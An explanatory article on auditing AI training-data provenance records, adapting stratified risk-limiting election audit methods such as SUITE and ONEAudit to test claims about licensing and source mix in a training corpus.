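# Auditing AI training-data records with a stratified mix of cheap aggregate checks and costly item-level review

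## Training-data records and what an auditor is asked to confirm

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it on a very large body of text, called the training corpus. After each batch of text, a training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to improve its predictions. Developers measure the corpus in tokens, which are words and word fragments, and the largest corpora contain more than ten trillion. The choice of text affects what the model can do. It also raises legal questions, because some of that text is other people's books, journalism or private messages. Outsiders who want to know what text a model was trained on mostly have to rely on what the developer tells them.

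Developers keep records of where their training data came from and what they did to it. An auditor checks whether those records match what the model trained on. Nobody can read ten trillion tokens, so the auditor combines cheap checks on the whole corpus with slow, expensive review of a few randomly drawn pieces. Election officials in the United States face a related problem after a vote, and statisticians have worked out how to combine different kinds of ballot checks while keeping the chance of error at or below a known limit. It is still an open question whether their method works for training data.

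### How a corpus comes together

Developers collect training data by running crawlers (programs that fetch web pages), downloading datasets others have assembled, buying licenses to archives, drawing on their own users' activity, and generating synthetic text with other models. Each method produces different records. A crawler logs addresses and times, a license comes with a contract, and a downloaded dataset has a version number and whatever description its maker attached.

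In the next step, filtering, software removes menus and code from the pages and discards spam, illegal material and text that scores badly on some measure of quality. The records of this step are the filter's code, its settings, and a count of documents in and out. An auditor who also has the raw pages can rerun the filter and check whether it keeps the same documents, but can't do this with only the count.

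Deduplication removes repeated text, which is common on the web, and ideally leaves a table linking each surviving copy to the deleted ones. A news agency's story may appear on two hundred websites under different terms of use, and the record gives the address and terms of whichever copy the software kept. That record can be accurate about the copy and still mislead anyone who wants to know whose text it is.

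The developer then decides what share of training each source gets. The model may be trained four times on a small, high-quality source but on only a tenth of a large one. A configuration file records these shares. A document's presence in the corpus therefore does not establish whether the model was trained on it, or how many times.

In the last step, a program shuffles the text into the order used for training. The developer can repeat the shuffle exactly by keeping the random seed, the number that started it. During training, the developer also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at successive moments. The training between two checkpoints is called a segment. A complete set of records would link every piece of text to the segment in which the model trained on it.

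### One record, field by field

This trail is generally called provenance. *Data Provenance*, a guide from the US research organization RAND, uses IBM's definition of provenance as a historical record of where data originated and how it was processed and transformed. A provenance record is one entry in that history. The invented example below is for a single web page. The page is an item, the unit that an auditor samples and examines.

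| Field | Entry | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Item | web-0048213907 | The same number in the manifest, the full list of items with their sizes |
| Source | gardenclub.example/pruning-roses | The crawler's log, or a web archive's copy |
| Collected | 14 March 2025 | The same log |
| Terms | Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 | The license notice as it stood on the page that day |
| Language | English | Reading the text |
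| Processing | Menus removed; quality score 0.81 against a threshold of 0.60; three duplicates dropped | Rerunning the software on the raw page |
| Length | 1,240 tokens | Recounting |
| Fingerprint | 9f2c…e41a | Recomputing it from the file |
| Use | Web portion, one pass, segment 212 | Training logs and the checkpoints on either side of segment 212 |

The fingerprint is a hash, a short string that a standard formula computes from the file. Changing a single letter of the text changes the hash, which is why RAND's guide lists hashing among the ways to check a document's integrity. An auditor can use the hash to confirm that the file hasn't changed, but not that the record's other fields are true.

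The rows take very different amounts of work to check. A computer can recount tokens for the whole corpus overnight, whereas confirming the license may mean finding out what a gardening club's website footer said in March 2025. The last row, "Use", differs in a more basic way because it concerns an event, the training run, which the auditor can't confirm by opening a file as they can with the fields above it.

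### From record to file, and from file to model

An auditor therefore has to check whether each record accurately describes its data file, and whether training on those files, and no other data, produced the model's weights.

Auditors have good reason to doubt record-to-file accuracy even when nobody is lying. *Data Provenance for AI*, from the MIT Center for Constructive Communication, traced the licenses, sources, creators and collection times of more than 1,800 text datasets. It found that on popular dataset hosting sites, license information was missing in over 68% of cases and error rates were above 50%. Those figures cover public hosting sites, mostly for data used in the later stages of training, and a developer's internal records may be much better. But a developer that downloads one of these datasets and copies the license field into its own records also copies any errors in it.

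The file-to-model connection is a harder problem, and Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, gave it a formal statement. A developer, the Prover, holds final weights *W\** that came from training on data *D\**. It reports some dataset *D* to an auditor, the Verifier. A sound protocol must do two things:

- If the report is honest, so that *D* = *D\**, the Verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − δ₁.
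- If the Prover reports any other dataset, the Verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − δ₂, whatever feasible trick the Prover used to make the report look right.

Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be far below one half. Choi and colleagues call this Proof-of-Training-Data, and they acknowledge that they offer heuristics toward it without proving that these meet the definition.

The obvious check, training the model again on the declared data and comparing the results, takes too much computing power to be practical. Choi and colleagues point out that a government doing this routinely would need as much computing power as all the developers together. The weights wouldn't match exactly either, because small hardware-level variations make every run come out slightly different. Any practical method has to examine much less than the whole run, so it will almost certainly miss a false report that differs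 from the truth in only a few documents. An auditor may therefore be able to confirm that most of the declared data was used, but probably not that a particular novel was left out.

Even if every record passes the record-to-file check, an auditor can't conclude that the developer trained on only the recorded files. A developer could record the correct license, date and fingerprint for each of ten million files, then train on those files plus a large collection of pirated books that appears in no record. An auditor could examine all ten million entries and find no error, because the pirated books have no entries. Finding unrecorded data takes different methods. Conversely, a developer can train on exactly the files it declared but record the wrong license for half of them.

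### What the law requires, and who may look

Choi and colleagues assume a Verifier who can see the training data, the code and the checkpoints. Current law provides for much less.

The European Union goes furthest. Article 53(1)(d) of its AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of the training content, covering every stage of training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the summary's format, which is deliberately coarse. Providers report the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. Those who scraped the web must name the top 10% of domains by volume of content, though smaller companies may name fewer. Public datasets need naming only if they exceed 3% of all the public data of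 their type. For commercially licensed data, providers state that licenses exist and whether they cover text, images or something else. They do not have to disclose the exact mix of sources.

The Commission explains that the Act calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" without being technically detailed, and that exactly how a company curates its data is a trade secret. The resulting summary may well be useful to a rights holder looking for leads, but it is close to useless to an auditor who needs to draw a sample, because it contains no individual items.

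Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, though models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, the European Commission's unit for this part of the Act, may verify that a provider filled in the template correctly and may request corrections. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission states that the Office will not carry out work-by-work assessments or check whether specific content went into a model. Its routine supervision therefore excludes the item-level review that an audit would need.

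Other provisions of the Act might be more promising for an auditor. Article 53(1)(a) requires providers to keep technical documentation, including the provenance of the data and the methods of cleaning and filtering, and to give it to the AI Office on request (some open-source models are exempt). Article 91 lets the Commission demand further information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, if necessary through independent experts, and access can include source code. Articles 91 and 92 don't mention the corpus or the checkpoints by name, so the Commission would have to use its powers to establish how far they cover either.

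Few providers complied early with the duty to publish a summary of their training data. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched in January 2026, before enforcement started, and found four summaries, all from smaller or open projects. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored the four, and a similar document from Microsoft, on 242 points. The Swiss Apertus models scored highest, with 92.9% for transparency, and Microsoft's document got 33.3%. Instead of stating whether it had used public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows the relevant privacy laws. The evaluators judged how completely and clearly each provider had filled in the form, so a high score is not evidence that the contents are true.

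California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026. Under *Civil Code section 3111*, developers of generative AI must post documentation on their websites with a "high-level summary" of their datasets. The twelve required points include the sources or owners, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, any cleaning or modification, the period of collection and the date of first use. These points match the fields in the invented record above fairly well, but they describe whole datasets, and the number of data points "may be in general ranges." The section doesn't give any official the right to inspect the underlying records. According to the encyclopedia entry *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*, OpenAI and Anthropic both addressed all twelve points without naming any dataset.

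Even this much is in dispute, because xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued to block the law. The company argues, among other things, that the law forces it to give up trade secrets. A federal judge declined to suspend the law, and on 18 November 2026 xAI asked an appeals court to reverse that decision (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The appeals court had not published a decision by 28 November.

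Only the newest commitment promises auditors. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

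According to the extracts in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), those auditors will assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended," with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as the named concerns. Neither this account nor Mascellino's lists training-data records. A company could still ask its auditor to cover them, and an auditor already working inside the company is better placed than anyone else to do so.

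### What a random sample can establish

Suppose an auditor does get access, and the developer claims that fewer than 5% of the provenance records for its billion-item corpus are wrong. The auditor draws 59 items uniformly at random from the manifest, investigates each thoroughly, and finds all 59 records correct.

If the claim is false, at least 5% of the records are wrong, so each draw has at most a 95% chance of picking a correct one. The chance of drawing 59 correct records in a row is then at most 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.85%. This number is the P-value, an upper bound on the chance of seeing evidence this favorable if the claim were false. People often misread it as the chance that the claim is false.

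Before looking at the records, the auditor has to set a risk limit, which is the greatest chance they will tolerate of confirming a false claim. They confirm the claim only if the P-value is no greater than this limit. With a risk limit of 5%, the 59 clean records suffice. Twenty clean records would not, since their P-value is 0.36, nor would 59 records with one error, for which the P-value is about 0.20. An auditor who wanted to allow for one error should have planned on 93 draws from the start. If the auditor keeps sampling after a disappointing result and uses the same formula, the chance of confirming a false claim is no longer guaranteed to stay within the risk limit.

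The number of draws an auditor needs barely depends on the size of the corpus. Fifty-nine draws are as informative for a billion items as for a million, which makes sampling attractive at such a scale. More draws are needed when errors are rarer. To support the claim that fewer than one record in 10,000 is wrong, the auditor would need about 30,000 clean draws. If each took an hour to review, the audit would require about 30,000 hours of work, which would be impractical. The sample is also drawn only from the manifest, so it provides no evidence about unlisted items, such as the pirated books in the earlier example.

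Election officials use the same reasoning in a risk-limiting audit, which checks paper ballots and has a known maximum chance of letting a wrong outcome stand. Some of these audits are hybrids, in which auditors compare ballots with their machine records where a record of each ballot exists and read the ballots alone where it doesn't. A training corpus is similarly uneven, with item-by-item records for some sources and little more than totals for others, so the hybrid design is natural to try, but it is still a proposal to be tested. No published audit has applied it to training data, and none of the legal regimes described above requires one. The analogy is also weak in one respect, because a voter marks the paper ballot, whereas an AI developer writes the records and also holds the files an auditor would check them against.

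## How election audits combine ballot polling with ballot-level comparison

Most American voters mark a paper ballot, which a scanner reads. Some scanners also keep a cast vote record (CVR) for each ballot, which lists the votes the scanner detected on it. Officials announce a winner from the machine totals and store the paper ballots. An auditor later examines those ballots to find out whether the announced winner really won.

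To draw ballots at random, the auditor needs a ballot manifest, which lists the batches of ballots and the number in each. The auditor uses it to turn a random number into an instruction such as "sheet 212 in box 17." Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026), in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, warn that manifest errors about as large as the margin can invalidate the audit. The margin here is the winner's lead in votes divided by the number of ballots cast, including blank ones.

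Suppose Alice is the reported winner and Bob the loser. If a cast-vote record (CVR) shows a vote for Alice but the paper ballot shows a vote for Bob, the record makes her lead look two votes larger than it is, which auditors call a two-vote overstatement. If the paper is blank, the overstatement is one vote. Errors in Bob's favor are understatements. As Bañuelos and Stark (2012) explain in *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies*, two-vote overstatements raise the P-value most, one-vote overstatements raise it less, and matches and understatements lower it.

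Alice really won if the net overstatement across all ballots is smaller than her reported lead. The audit tests only this condition, so it can confirm her win even if the reported totals are somewhat wrong.

### Polling and comparison

In a ballot-polling audit, the auditor reads randomly drawn ballots and doesn't look at any CVRs. Suppose Alice reportedly leads Bob by 5%. If the report is right and no ballots are blank, 52.5% of the ballots are for Alice and 47.5% are for Bob. One ballot gives the auditor very little evidence, because a vote for Bob is almost as likely as a vote for Alice.

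Spertus, Glazer and Stark (2025), in *Dice, but don't slice*, explain the calculation as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and, before each draw, bets 5% of their money on Alice at even odds. If Alice didn't win, the bets are fair at best, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most one in twenty. The P-value is therefore 1 divided by the gambler's money, and with a 5% risk limit the auditor can stop at $20. If Alice did win by 5%, the money grows by about 0.125% per ballot on average, so reaching $20 takes about 2,400 ballots. Unlike the fixed sample of 59 records in the earlier example, this method lets the auditor check the result after every draw and keep sampling if the P-value is still above the risk limit.

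In a ballot-level comparison audit, the auditor draws a cast vote record (CVR) at random and compares it with the matching paper ballot. If Alice didn't win, the CVRs must overstate her lead by at least five votes per hundred ballots. One ballot can account for at most two of those votes, so at least 2.5% of the ballots must have a wrong CVR. The chance of drawing 119 ballots without finding an error is then at most 0.975¹¹⁹, or about 4.9%. So 119 matches are enough, whereas ballot polling would take thousands of ballots.

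These rough figures agree well with published ones. For this margin and risk limit, Stark's *Overstatement-Net-Equivalent Risk-Limiting Audit* (2023) gives about 2,300 ballots for polling and 125 for comparison. According to Fuller and colleagues, the polling sample grows in proportion to log(1/α)/μ² and the comparison sample in proportion to log(1/α)/μ, where α is the risk limit and μ the margin. Halving the margin therefore doubles the comparison sample and quadruples the polling sample. The risk limit matters much less, since tightening it from 10% to 5% adds only about 30% to either sample.

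For two candidates, few blank ballots and accurate records, doubling those expressions (with natural logarithms) gives a fair estimate. At a 5% risk limit, the results are:

| Margin | Ballots to poll | Ballots to compare |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 150 | 30 |
| 10% | 600 | 60 |
| 5% | 2,400 | 120 |
| 2% | 15,000 | 300 |
| 1% | 60,000 | 600 |

Ballot polling and ballot-level comparison can use the same statistics. In *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits*, Stark (2020) introduced an approach called SHANGRLA, which reduces both methods to checking whether the average of a list of numbers is above ½. For polling, each ballot gets 1 if it shows a vote for Alice, 0 for Bob and ½ for anything else, and Alice won if the average is above ½.

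In a ballot-level comparison audit, each ballot gets a number that depends on the error in its cast vote record. With a 5% margin, a ballot that matches its record scores about 0.513, a one-vote overstatement scores 0.256 and a two-vote overstatement scores 0. Again, Alice won if the average over all ballots is above ½. An auditor can therefore use any valid test for an average in either kind of audit.

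SHANGRLA also covers contests in which the winner needs more than some fraction *f* of the valid votes. A vote for Alice then scores 1/(2*f*), a vote for anyone else scores 0, and an invalid ballot scores ½. This version is closer to what an auditor of training data would need, because a claim such as "more than 95% of the records are correct" has a threshold but no losing candidate.

### Where the costs lie

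Ballot polling and ballot-level comparison both require someone to fetch particular sheets of paper and read them, so polling is not just a check on totals. Polling takes little setup, because the auditor needs only the manifest and the reported result, but it requires a great many ballots when the margin is small. Comparison requires few ballots, but it needs a cast vote record (CVR) for every ballot and a way to find the sheet each CVR describes. For training data, the counterpart of polling would be reading randomly drawn items without using their records. Running software over the whole corpus is a different kind of check, and the election formulas for polling don't apply to it.

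Finding the right paper ballot can be the hardest part of ballot-level comparison. Fuller and colleagues explain that when voters feed their own ballots into a scanner, it drops them into a bin in random order to protect privacy. Some of these scanners print an identifier on each ballot, but an auditor still has to look through half of the shuffled batch, on average, to find a particular one. Officials can instead rescan the ballots in a known order, which requires handling all of them.

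Even polling can be slow to set up, because every method needs a manifest. In Fuller and colleagues' model, making an exact manifest takes 95% to 99% of total audit time in large states at moderate margins.

Fuller and colleagues propose avoiding the search by starting from the paper. The auditor pulls a random sheet from the box, reads its identifier and looks up the CVR. This is much easier, but someone could exploit it to change the result. If several ballots carry the same identifier, they all lead to one CVR, and other CVRs may then describe ballots that don't exist. The auditor never checks those invented CVRs because the sample is drawn only from the paper.

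The method therefore includes a test for repeated identifiers, which needs a sample that grows with the square root of the number of ballots. Even with this test, for an electorate the size of a congressional district and margins between 0.5% and 1%, the combined procedure needs over 77% fewer ballots than ballot polling.

### Colorado's mixed equipment

Colorado law has required risk-limiting audits since 2017. In *Next Steps for the Colorado Risk-Limiting Audit (CORLA) Program*, Lindeman, McBurnett and colleagues (2018) expected that by June 2018, 98.2% of active voters would live in counties whose voting systems could link each cast vote record (CVR) to its paper ballot. The other counties had older systems that couldn't make this link.

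For a local contest, each county could use whichever method suited its equipment. A race for governor was harder to audit because the outcome depends on the statewide margin, so a county can't settle its own part of the contest separately. Nobody had published a way to combine polling in some counties with comparison in others.

Lindeman and colleagues went through the simpler options and disliked most of them:

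- Counties with older systems could count all their ballots by hand. That would put the whole burden on them.
- Auditors could assume the worst possible errors in those counties, subtract them from the statewide margin and audit the rest against what was left. A close race might then require full hand counts elsewhere.
- Auditors could sample the whole state but treat every ballot from an older system as a two-vote overstatement. If 1.8% of ballots came from such systems, this would use up 3.6 percentage points of margin, and no closer race could pass without a full count.
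- Every county could use polling, which would waste the CVRs that covered nearly all voters.

Auditors could also compare whole batches with their machine subtotals, but some counties would have had to change how they sorted and reported ballots. Lindeman and colleagues instead recommended a hybrid audit, with ballots from counties that have cast vote records (CVRs) in one stratum and all other ballots in another. Auditors would sample each stratum independently, using ballot-level comparison in the first and ballot polling in the second.

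In the simplest version of this design, auditors decide how much error to tolerate in each stratum before they see any ballots, then audit each stratum as if it were a separate election. But a poor choice of tolerances can make the audit much longer than necessary.

### SUITE, step by step

*Risk-Limiting Audits by Stratified Union-Intersection Tests of Elections (SUITE)* (Ottoboni, Stark and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that lets auditors use ballot polling in one stratum and ballot-level comparison in another. Auditors consider every way of dividing the error between the strata and use the least favorable one.

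In a hypothetical contest between Alice and Bob, voters cast 100,000 valid ballots, 90,000 in counties with CVRs and 10,000 elsewhere. The reported result is a tie in the CVR counties and 6,000 votes to 4,000 for Alice in the others, so she leads by 2,000 votes overall. Auditors compare 300 ballots with their CVRs and find no errors. They also poll 200 ballots from the other counties and find 120 for Alice and 80 for Bob, matching the reported proportions.

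Alice didn't win if the net overstatement of her margin across both strata is at least 2,000 votes. All of that error could be in the CVR counties, all of it could be in the others, or each stratum could have 1,000 votes of it. The CVR counties could also have 2,500 votes of overstatement, partly offset by an error of 500 votes against Alice elsewhere. The hypothesis that she didn't win is the union of all such possibilities.

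Let *V* be the reported lead, and let ω₁ and ω₂ be the overstatements of that lead in the two strata. Then ω₁ + ω₂ ≥ *V* exactly when some number λ satisfies both ω₁ ≥ λ*V* and ω₂ ≥ (1 − λ)*V*. Each value of λ splits the error differently between the strata, and auditors can confirm the result only if they can reject every split.

An even split puts 1,000 votes of overstatement in each stratum. In the CVR counties, that requires at least 500 wrong CVRs among 90,000. The chance that all 300 sampled CVRs are correct is then at most (1 − 500/90,000)³⁰⁰, which gives a P-value of 0.19. In the other counties, it would mean that Alice's true share was 55% rather than the reported 60%. The chance of finding at least 120 votes for her in a sample of 200 would then be about 0.09, which is the P-value for that stratum.

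Neither number is convincing alone, but the samples are independent and auditors can combine them. SUITE uses a formula due to the statistician Ronald Fisher. Auditors calculate −2(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂) and look up how often a chi-square distribution with four degrees of freedom produces a value at least that large. For two strata, this is the same as multiplying the P-values to get *k* and then calculating *k*(1 − ln *k*). Here the answer is about 0.08. Repeating the calculation for other splits gives:

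| Votes of error in CVR counties | Votes of error elsewhere | P-value, comparison | P-value, polling | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1.00 | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| 500 | 1,500 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 1,500 | 500 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.035 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 2,500 | −500 | 0.015 | 0.79 | 0.06 |

The overall P-value is the largest in the last column, about 0.10. Auditors can't use a smaller value, because any of these splits might be the true one and the risk limit has to hold whichever it is. With a 5% risk limit, they couldn't confirm the result from these samples. If they had planned on 500 comparisons from the start and found no errors, the largest combined P-value would have been about 0.03, and they could have stopped the audit.

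SUITE is more elaborate than this example. It uses tests that stay valid as the sample grows, and it allows for an unknown number of blank ballots in the polling stratum. Software searches the range of splits for the maximum.

Ottoboni and colleagues tried the method on a hypothetical contest with 110,000 ballots, a 1.8% margin and a 10% risk limit. About 9% of the ballots had no cast vote record (CVR). Comparing 700 ballots with their CVRs and polling 500 of the ballots without CVRs confirmed a correct result in 94% of 10,000 simulations. In the other 6%, the auditors would have needed to examine more ballots. If every ballot had a linked CVR, 263 comparisons without an error would have sufficed. Using only ballot polling for the whole contest would have taken about 14,000 ballots.

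The hybrid sample was less than a tenth the size of the polling sample, but more than four times the size of a full ballot-level comparison sample. Missing cast vote records (CVRs) caused most of that extra work, since over 40% of the sampled ballots came from the 9% of the electorate without CVRs.

When the margin is wide, the choice of method makes little difference to how many ballots auditors must check. In a second hypothetical contest, with 2 million ballots, a margin of about 20% and a 5% risk limit, 43 comparisons and 15 polled ballots were enough in every simulation, compared with 31 ballots for a full comparison audit. Ottoboni and colleagues also ran an example in which the reported margin was just over 1% but the contest was actually a tie. After 500 comparisons and 1,000 polled ballots, the largest combined P-value was over 25%, so the auditors would rightly have had to continue.

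### The Kalamazoo pilot and later methods

Auditors in Kalamazoo, Michigan, were the first to use SUITE on a real election. According to the Michigan Bureau of Elections, three cities held pilot audits in December 2018, after that November's election. Only Kalamazoo completed a hybrid audit. The Brennan Center reports that the state and the city clerks worked with outside experts, including Stark and Ottoboni. Michigan held statewide pilots in 2020, according to Verified Voting.

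Kalamazoo had 5,294 ballots with linked CVRs and 22,372 without. Auditors compared 8 ballots with their CVRs, found no errors, and polled 32 of the ballots without CVRs. Of those 32, 23 showed votes for Gretchen Whitmer, the reported winner in the race for governor, and 8 for Bill Schuette, the runner-up. SUITE gave a P-value of 0.037. Forty ballots could be enough because Whitmer led by about 55 percentage points in the city.

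Spertus and Stark (2022), in *Sweeter than SUITE*, reanalyzed the same 40 ballots with newer methods. They lowered the P-value to 0.022 by using better tests within each stratum while still combining the results with Fisher's formula. When they also changed how they combined the strata, it fell to 0.003.

The gambler best illustrates that second change. When the tests in both strata take the form of bets, the gambler can carry the winnings from one stratum into the other, so the two results multiply. Turning $1 into $10 in each stratum makes $100, for a P-value of 0.01. Fisher's formula combines a P-value of 0.1 from each stratum into 0.056, which is weaker evidence. But when results multiply, a gambler who loses heavily in one stratum loses much of what they won in the other. Fisher's formula limits the effect of a bad result because no stratum's P-value can exceed 1. Spertus and Stark found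 that multiplication usually works better if auditors choose carefully which stratum to sample next, and that Fisher's formula is safer if they don't.

They also tried another family of tests, empirical Bernstein, and got P-values of 0.084 and 0.291 from the same ballots. All five P-values are valid, but auditors have to choose their method before they see the data. If they ran all five calculations and reported only the smallest, the risk limit would no longer hold.

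One practical advantage of the empirical Bernstein tests is that they can handle many strata. The software for SUITE handles only two, because the search over splits quickly becomes unmanageable with more. The empirical Bernstein tests make this search much simpler, so Spertus and Stark could treat each of California's 58 counties as a stratum. In their simulated polling audit of the 2020 presidential election there, with a 5% risk limit, 70,580 ballots were enough about 91% of the time. The calculation took 3.5 seconds.

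The sample was very large for such a one-sided contest. In the ONEAudit paper, Stark estimates that polling the same contest without strata would take about 72 ballots on average. The less powerful test accounts for part of the difference, but an auditor who wants a separate stratum for each of several dozen data sources should still expect to need a larger sample.

### Doing without strata

Stark's ONEAudit is another way to handle missing CVRs. Auditors create the missing records from batch totals, then run an ordinary comparison audit on all the ballots together. This works because the net overstatement is the reported lead minus the true lead, so every set of CVRs that adds up to the reported totals has the same net overstatement, even if its individual entries are fictitious.

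Suppose a precinct of 1,000 voters reports 900 votes for Alice and 100 for Bob, a lead of 800. Auditors give every ballot the same reference value, 0.8 votes, which is Alice's average lead per ballot. When they draw a ballot for Alice, the reference value is 0.2 too low, and when they draw one for Bob, it is 1.8 too high. If the precinct's totals are right, the errors cancel, because 900 ballots at −0.2 and 100 at +1.8 add up to zero. If somebody has inflated Alice's total, the errors don't cancel, and with enough draws the auditors will detect the discrepancy.

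The method works best when the ballots in a batch are nearly all alike. Stark considers 20,000 ballots, half with cast vote records (CVRs) and half in ten precincts without them, with a 5% margin and a 5% risk limit. If each precinct splits 900 to 100, with some precincts favoring Alice and others Bob, ONEAudit requires checking about 800 ballots. If each splits 990 to 10, it requires about 170. Ballot polling would require 2,300 in either case, and ballot-level comparison with a full set of CVRs would require 125.

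If auditors have only the overall totals, ONEAudit is algebraically the same as polling, and with a badly chosen test it can require a larger sample. For Georgia's 2022 contest for secretary of state, Stark estimated that auditors would need to examine 1,380 ballots with ONEAudit and 700 with polling, though a different test should eliminate the difference.

On the Kalamazoo ballots, ONEAudit gives a P-value of about 0.020, close to the better Fisher result. Stark presents this only as a numerical illustration because the calculation assumes one random sample from all the ballots, and the Kalamazoo auditors drew two samples.

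Auditors could still divide the ballots into strata and use ONEAudit's reference values within them. Spertus and colleagues simulated this for contests in which half the ballots had CVRs, and it increased the workload in all sixteen scenarios, by about 25% on average. Stratifying usually helps when the strata have different averages, but when the reported totals are right, the average error is zero in every batch and therefore the same in every stratum.

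Choosing better bets helped much more. For San Francisco's 2024 mayoral election, with 1.6 million ballot cards, it reduced the estimated sample from about 200 cards to about 100.

State law can still make stratification necessary. California requires each jurisdiction to draw its own audit sample, so the sample for any contest that crosses a jurisdictional boundary is stratified. Colorado draws its samples centrally, which gives auditors more freedom. Strata also let auditors start on one group of ballots before officials have finished counting another.

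Spertus and colleagues also say that strata might save work if some groups had far more errors than others, though they didn't test this. They doubt that this happens in elections unless something has gone badly wrong. It may be normal in training data, because license information on public hosting sites is often missing or wrong. Their result is therefore weaker evidence against stratifying a corpus than against stratifying an election.

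### What the guarantee depends on

All of these methods assume that the paper ballots record voters' choices correctly. Stark stresses that a risk-limiting audit checks only the counting and can't limit the risk of a wrong outcome if the paper trail isn't trustworthy. Some voters make their choices on a touchscreen device that prints their ballot. Experiments have found that few voters check the printout or notice mistakes in it. If the device prints wrong names and nobody notices, auditors can read every ballot correctly and still confirm the wrong winner.

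Before anyone relies on the sample, somebody has to carry out a compliance audit, which examines whether the paper record is complete and whether officials kept it secure from voting until the end of the audit. The compliance audit has no risk limit of its own, and the 5% or 10% risk limit that auditors quote applies only if the compliance audit reached the right conclusion.

The auditors need an upper limit on the number of ballots cast, because without one there could be any number of missing votes for the loser. If they draw a ballot and can't find it, Bañuelos and Stark have them treat it as a vote for the loser, the worst case for the reported winner, rather than draw a replacement. This keeps the risk limit valid and removes any advantage from losing inconvenient ballots, though an audit with many missing ballots will take longer or fail to confirm the result.

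A risk-limiting audit requires officials who are willing and able to count every ballot by hand. If the sample never becomes convincing, the auditors continue until they have examined all the ballots, and the full count replaces the reported result. The audit therefore corrects a wrong outcome but never overturns a right one, because unlucky draws lead only to more counting. A training corpus is too large to review in full, so if the sample isn't convincing, the auditor can only leave the developer's claim unconfirmed, even when it is true.

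## Stating a claim that a sample can test

Before drawing a sample, the auditor and the developer have to agree on a claim about the whole corpus that the sample can test. An election auditor already has such a claim, because officials have announced a winner and a margin. But a provenance record links one web page to one address and one license, and even a billion such records don't contain an overall result that a sample could confirm.

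A risk-limiting audit can test claims that don't resemble election results. *RiLACS* (2021) defines such an audit as a test of an assertion announced beforehand, for example that a margin is as large as officials reported. For training data, the auditor can give every item a value from 0 to 1 and test whether the average over the corpus is on the right side of a limit.

### Turning a claim into an average

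One claim a sample can test is that under 2% of tokens lack a license. Each token gets 1 if no license covers it and 0 if one does, and the claim is true if the average across all tokens is below 0.02. Nobody can judge a token alone, so the reviewer examines the document around it. A document can get a fraction. If a license covers an article but not the long poem it quotes, and the poem makes up 30% of the article's tokens, the article gets 0.3.

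Stark's scoring rule for contests with a required vote share gives the same test in election form. With a required share of 98%, a licensed token scores 1/1.96, or about 0.510, an unlicensed one scores 0, and the claim is true if the average is above ½. But an auditor who borrows this rule should change how it treats unclear cases. The rule scores an invalid ballot ½, which excludes it from the vote share. Suppose 90% of tokens have a license, 1% have none, and nobody can establish the status of the other 9%. If the unclear tokens score ½, the average is 0.504 and the claim passes. If they score 0, the average is 0.459 and it fails. Scoring them ½ would reward a developer for losing paperwork, so 0 is the safer choice. Election auditors treat a missing ballot in much the same way.

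The values also need an upper bound. Stark points out that without one, a single extreme value could make a result wrong, and ruling that out would take a prohibitively large sample. A claim about the total damages a developer might owe rights holders would have this problem unless someone capped the amount per work.

The margin of a data claim is the gap between the recorded figure and the claimed limit. If the limit is 2% and the developer's records list 0.5% of tokens as unlicensed, the claim can be false only if at least 1.5% of tokens have a record that wrongly shows a license. An auditor who compares 199 randomly drawn records with the facts and finds no such error can confirm the claim at a 5% risk limit, since 0.985¹⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. If the records list 1.9% as unlicensed, the margin shrinks to 0.1% and the auditor needs 2,995 clean comparisons. A developer can therefore make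 its own audit cheaper by making a weaker claim than its records suggest.

Testing a claim about the mix of sources requires more than one average. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented language model, lists six sources, from web pages (76.1% of tokens) down to Wikipedia and Wikibooks (0.04%). To test whether the declared shares are right within one percentage point, the auditor assigns each token 1 if it comes from the web and 0 if it doesn't, then tests whether the average is above 75.1% and whether it is below 77.1%. The auditor does the same for the other sources. This gives ten assertions instead of twelve, because two of the declared shares are too small to be overstated by a full point.

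Stark shows that ten tests don't need a stricter risk limit on each if the auditor confirms the claim only when all ten pass. If one of the assertions is false, the chance that all ten pass is no greater than the chance that the false one passes. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, divide the 5% among the ten when the auditor wants to publish separate findings, each valid whatever happens to the rest. With a 1% limit, this raises the number of clean draws for each finding from 299 to 528.

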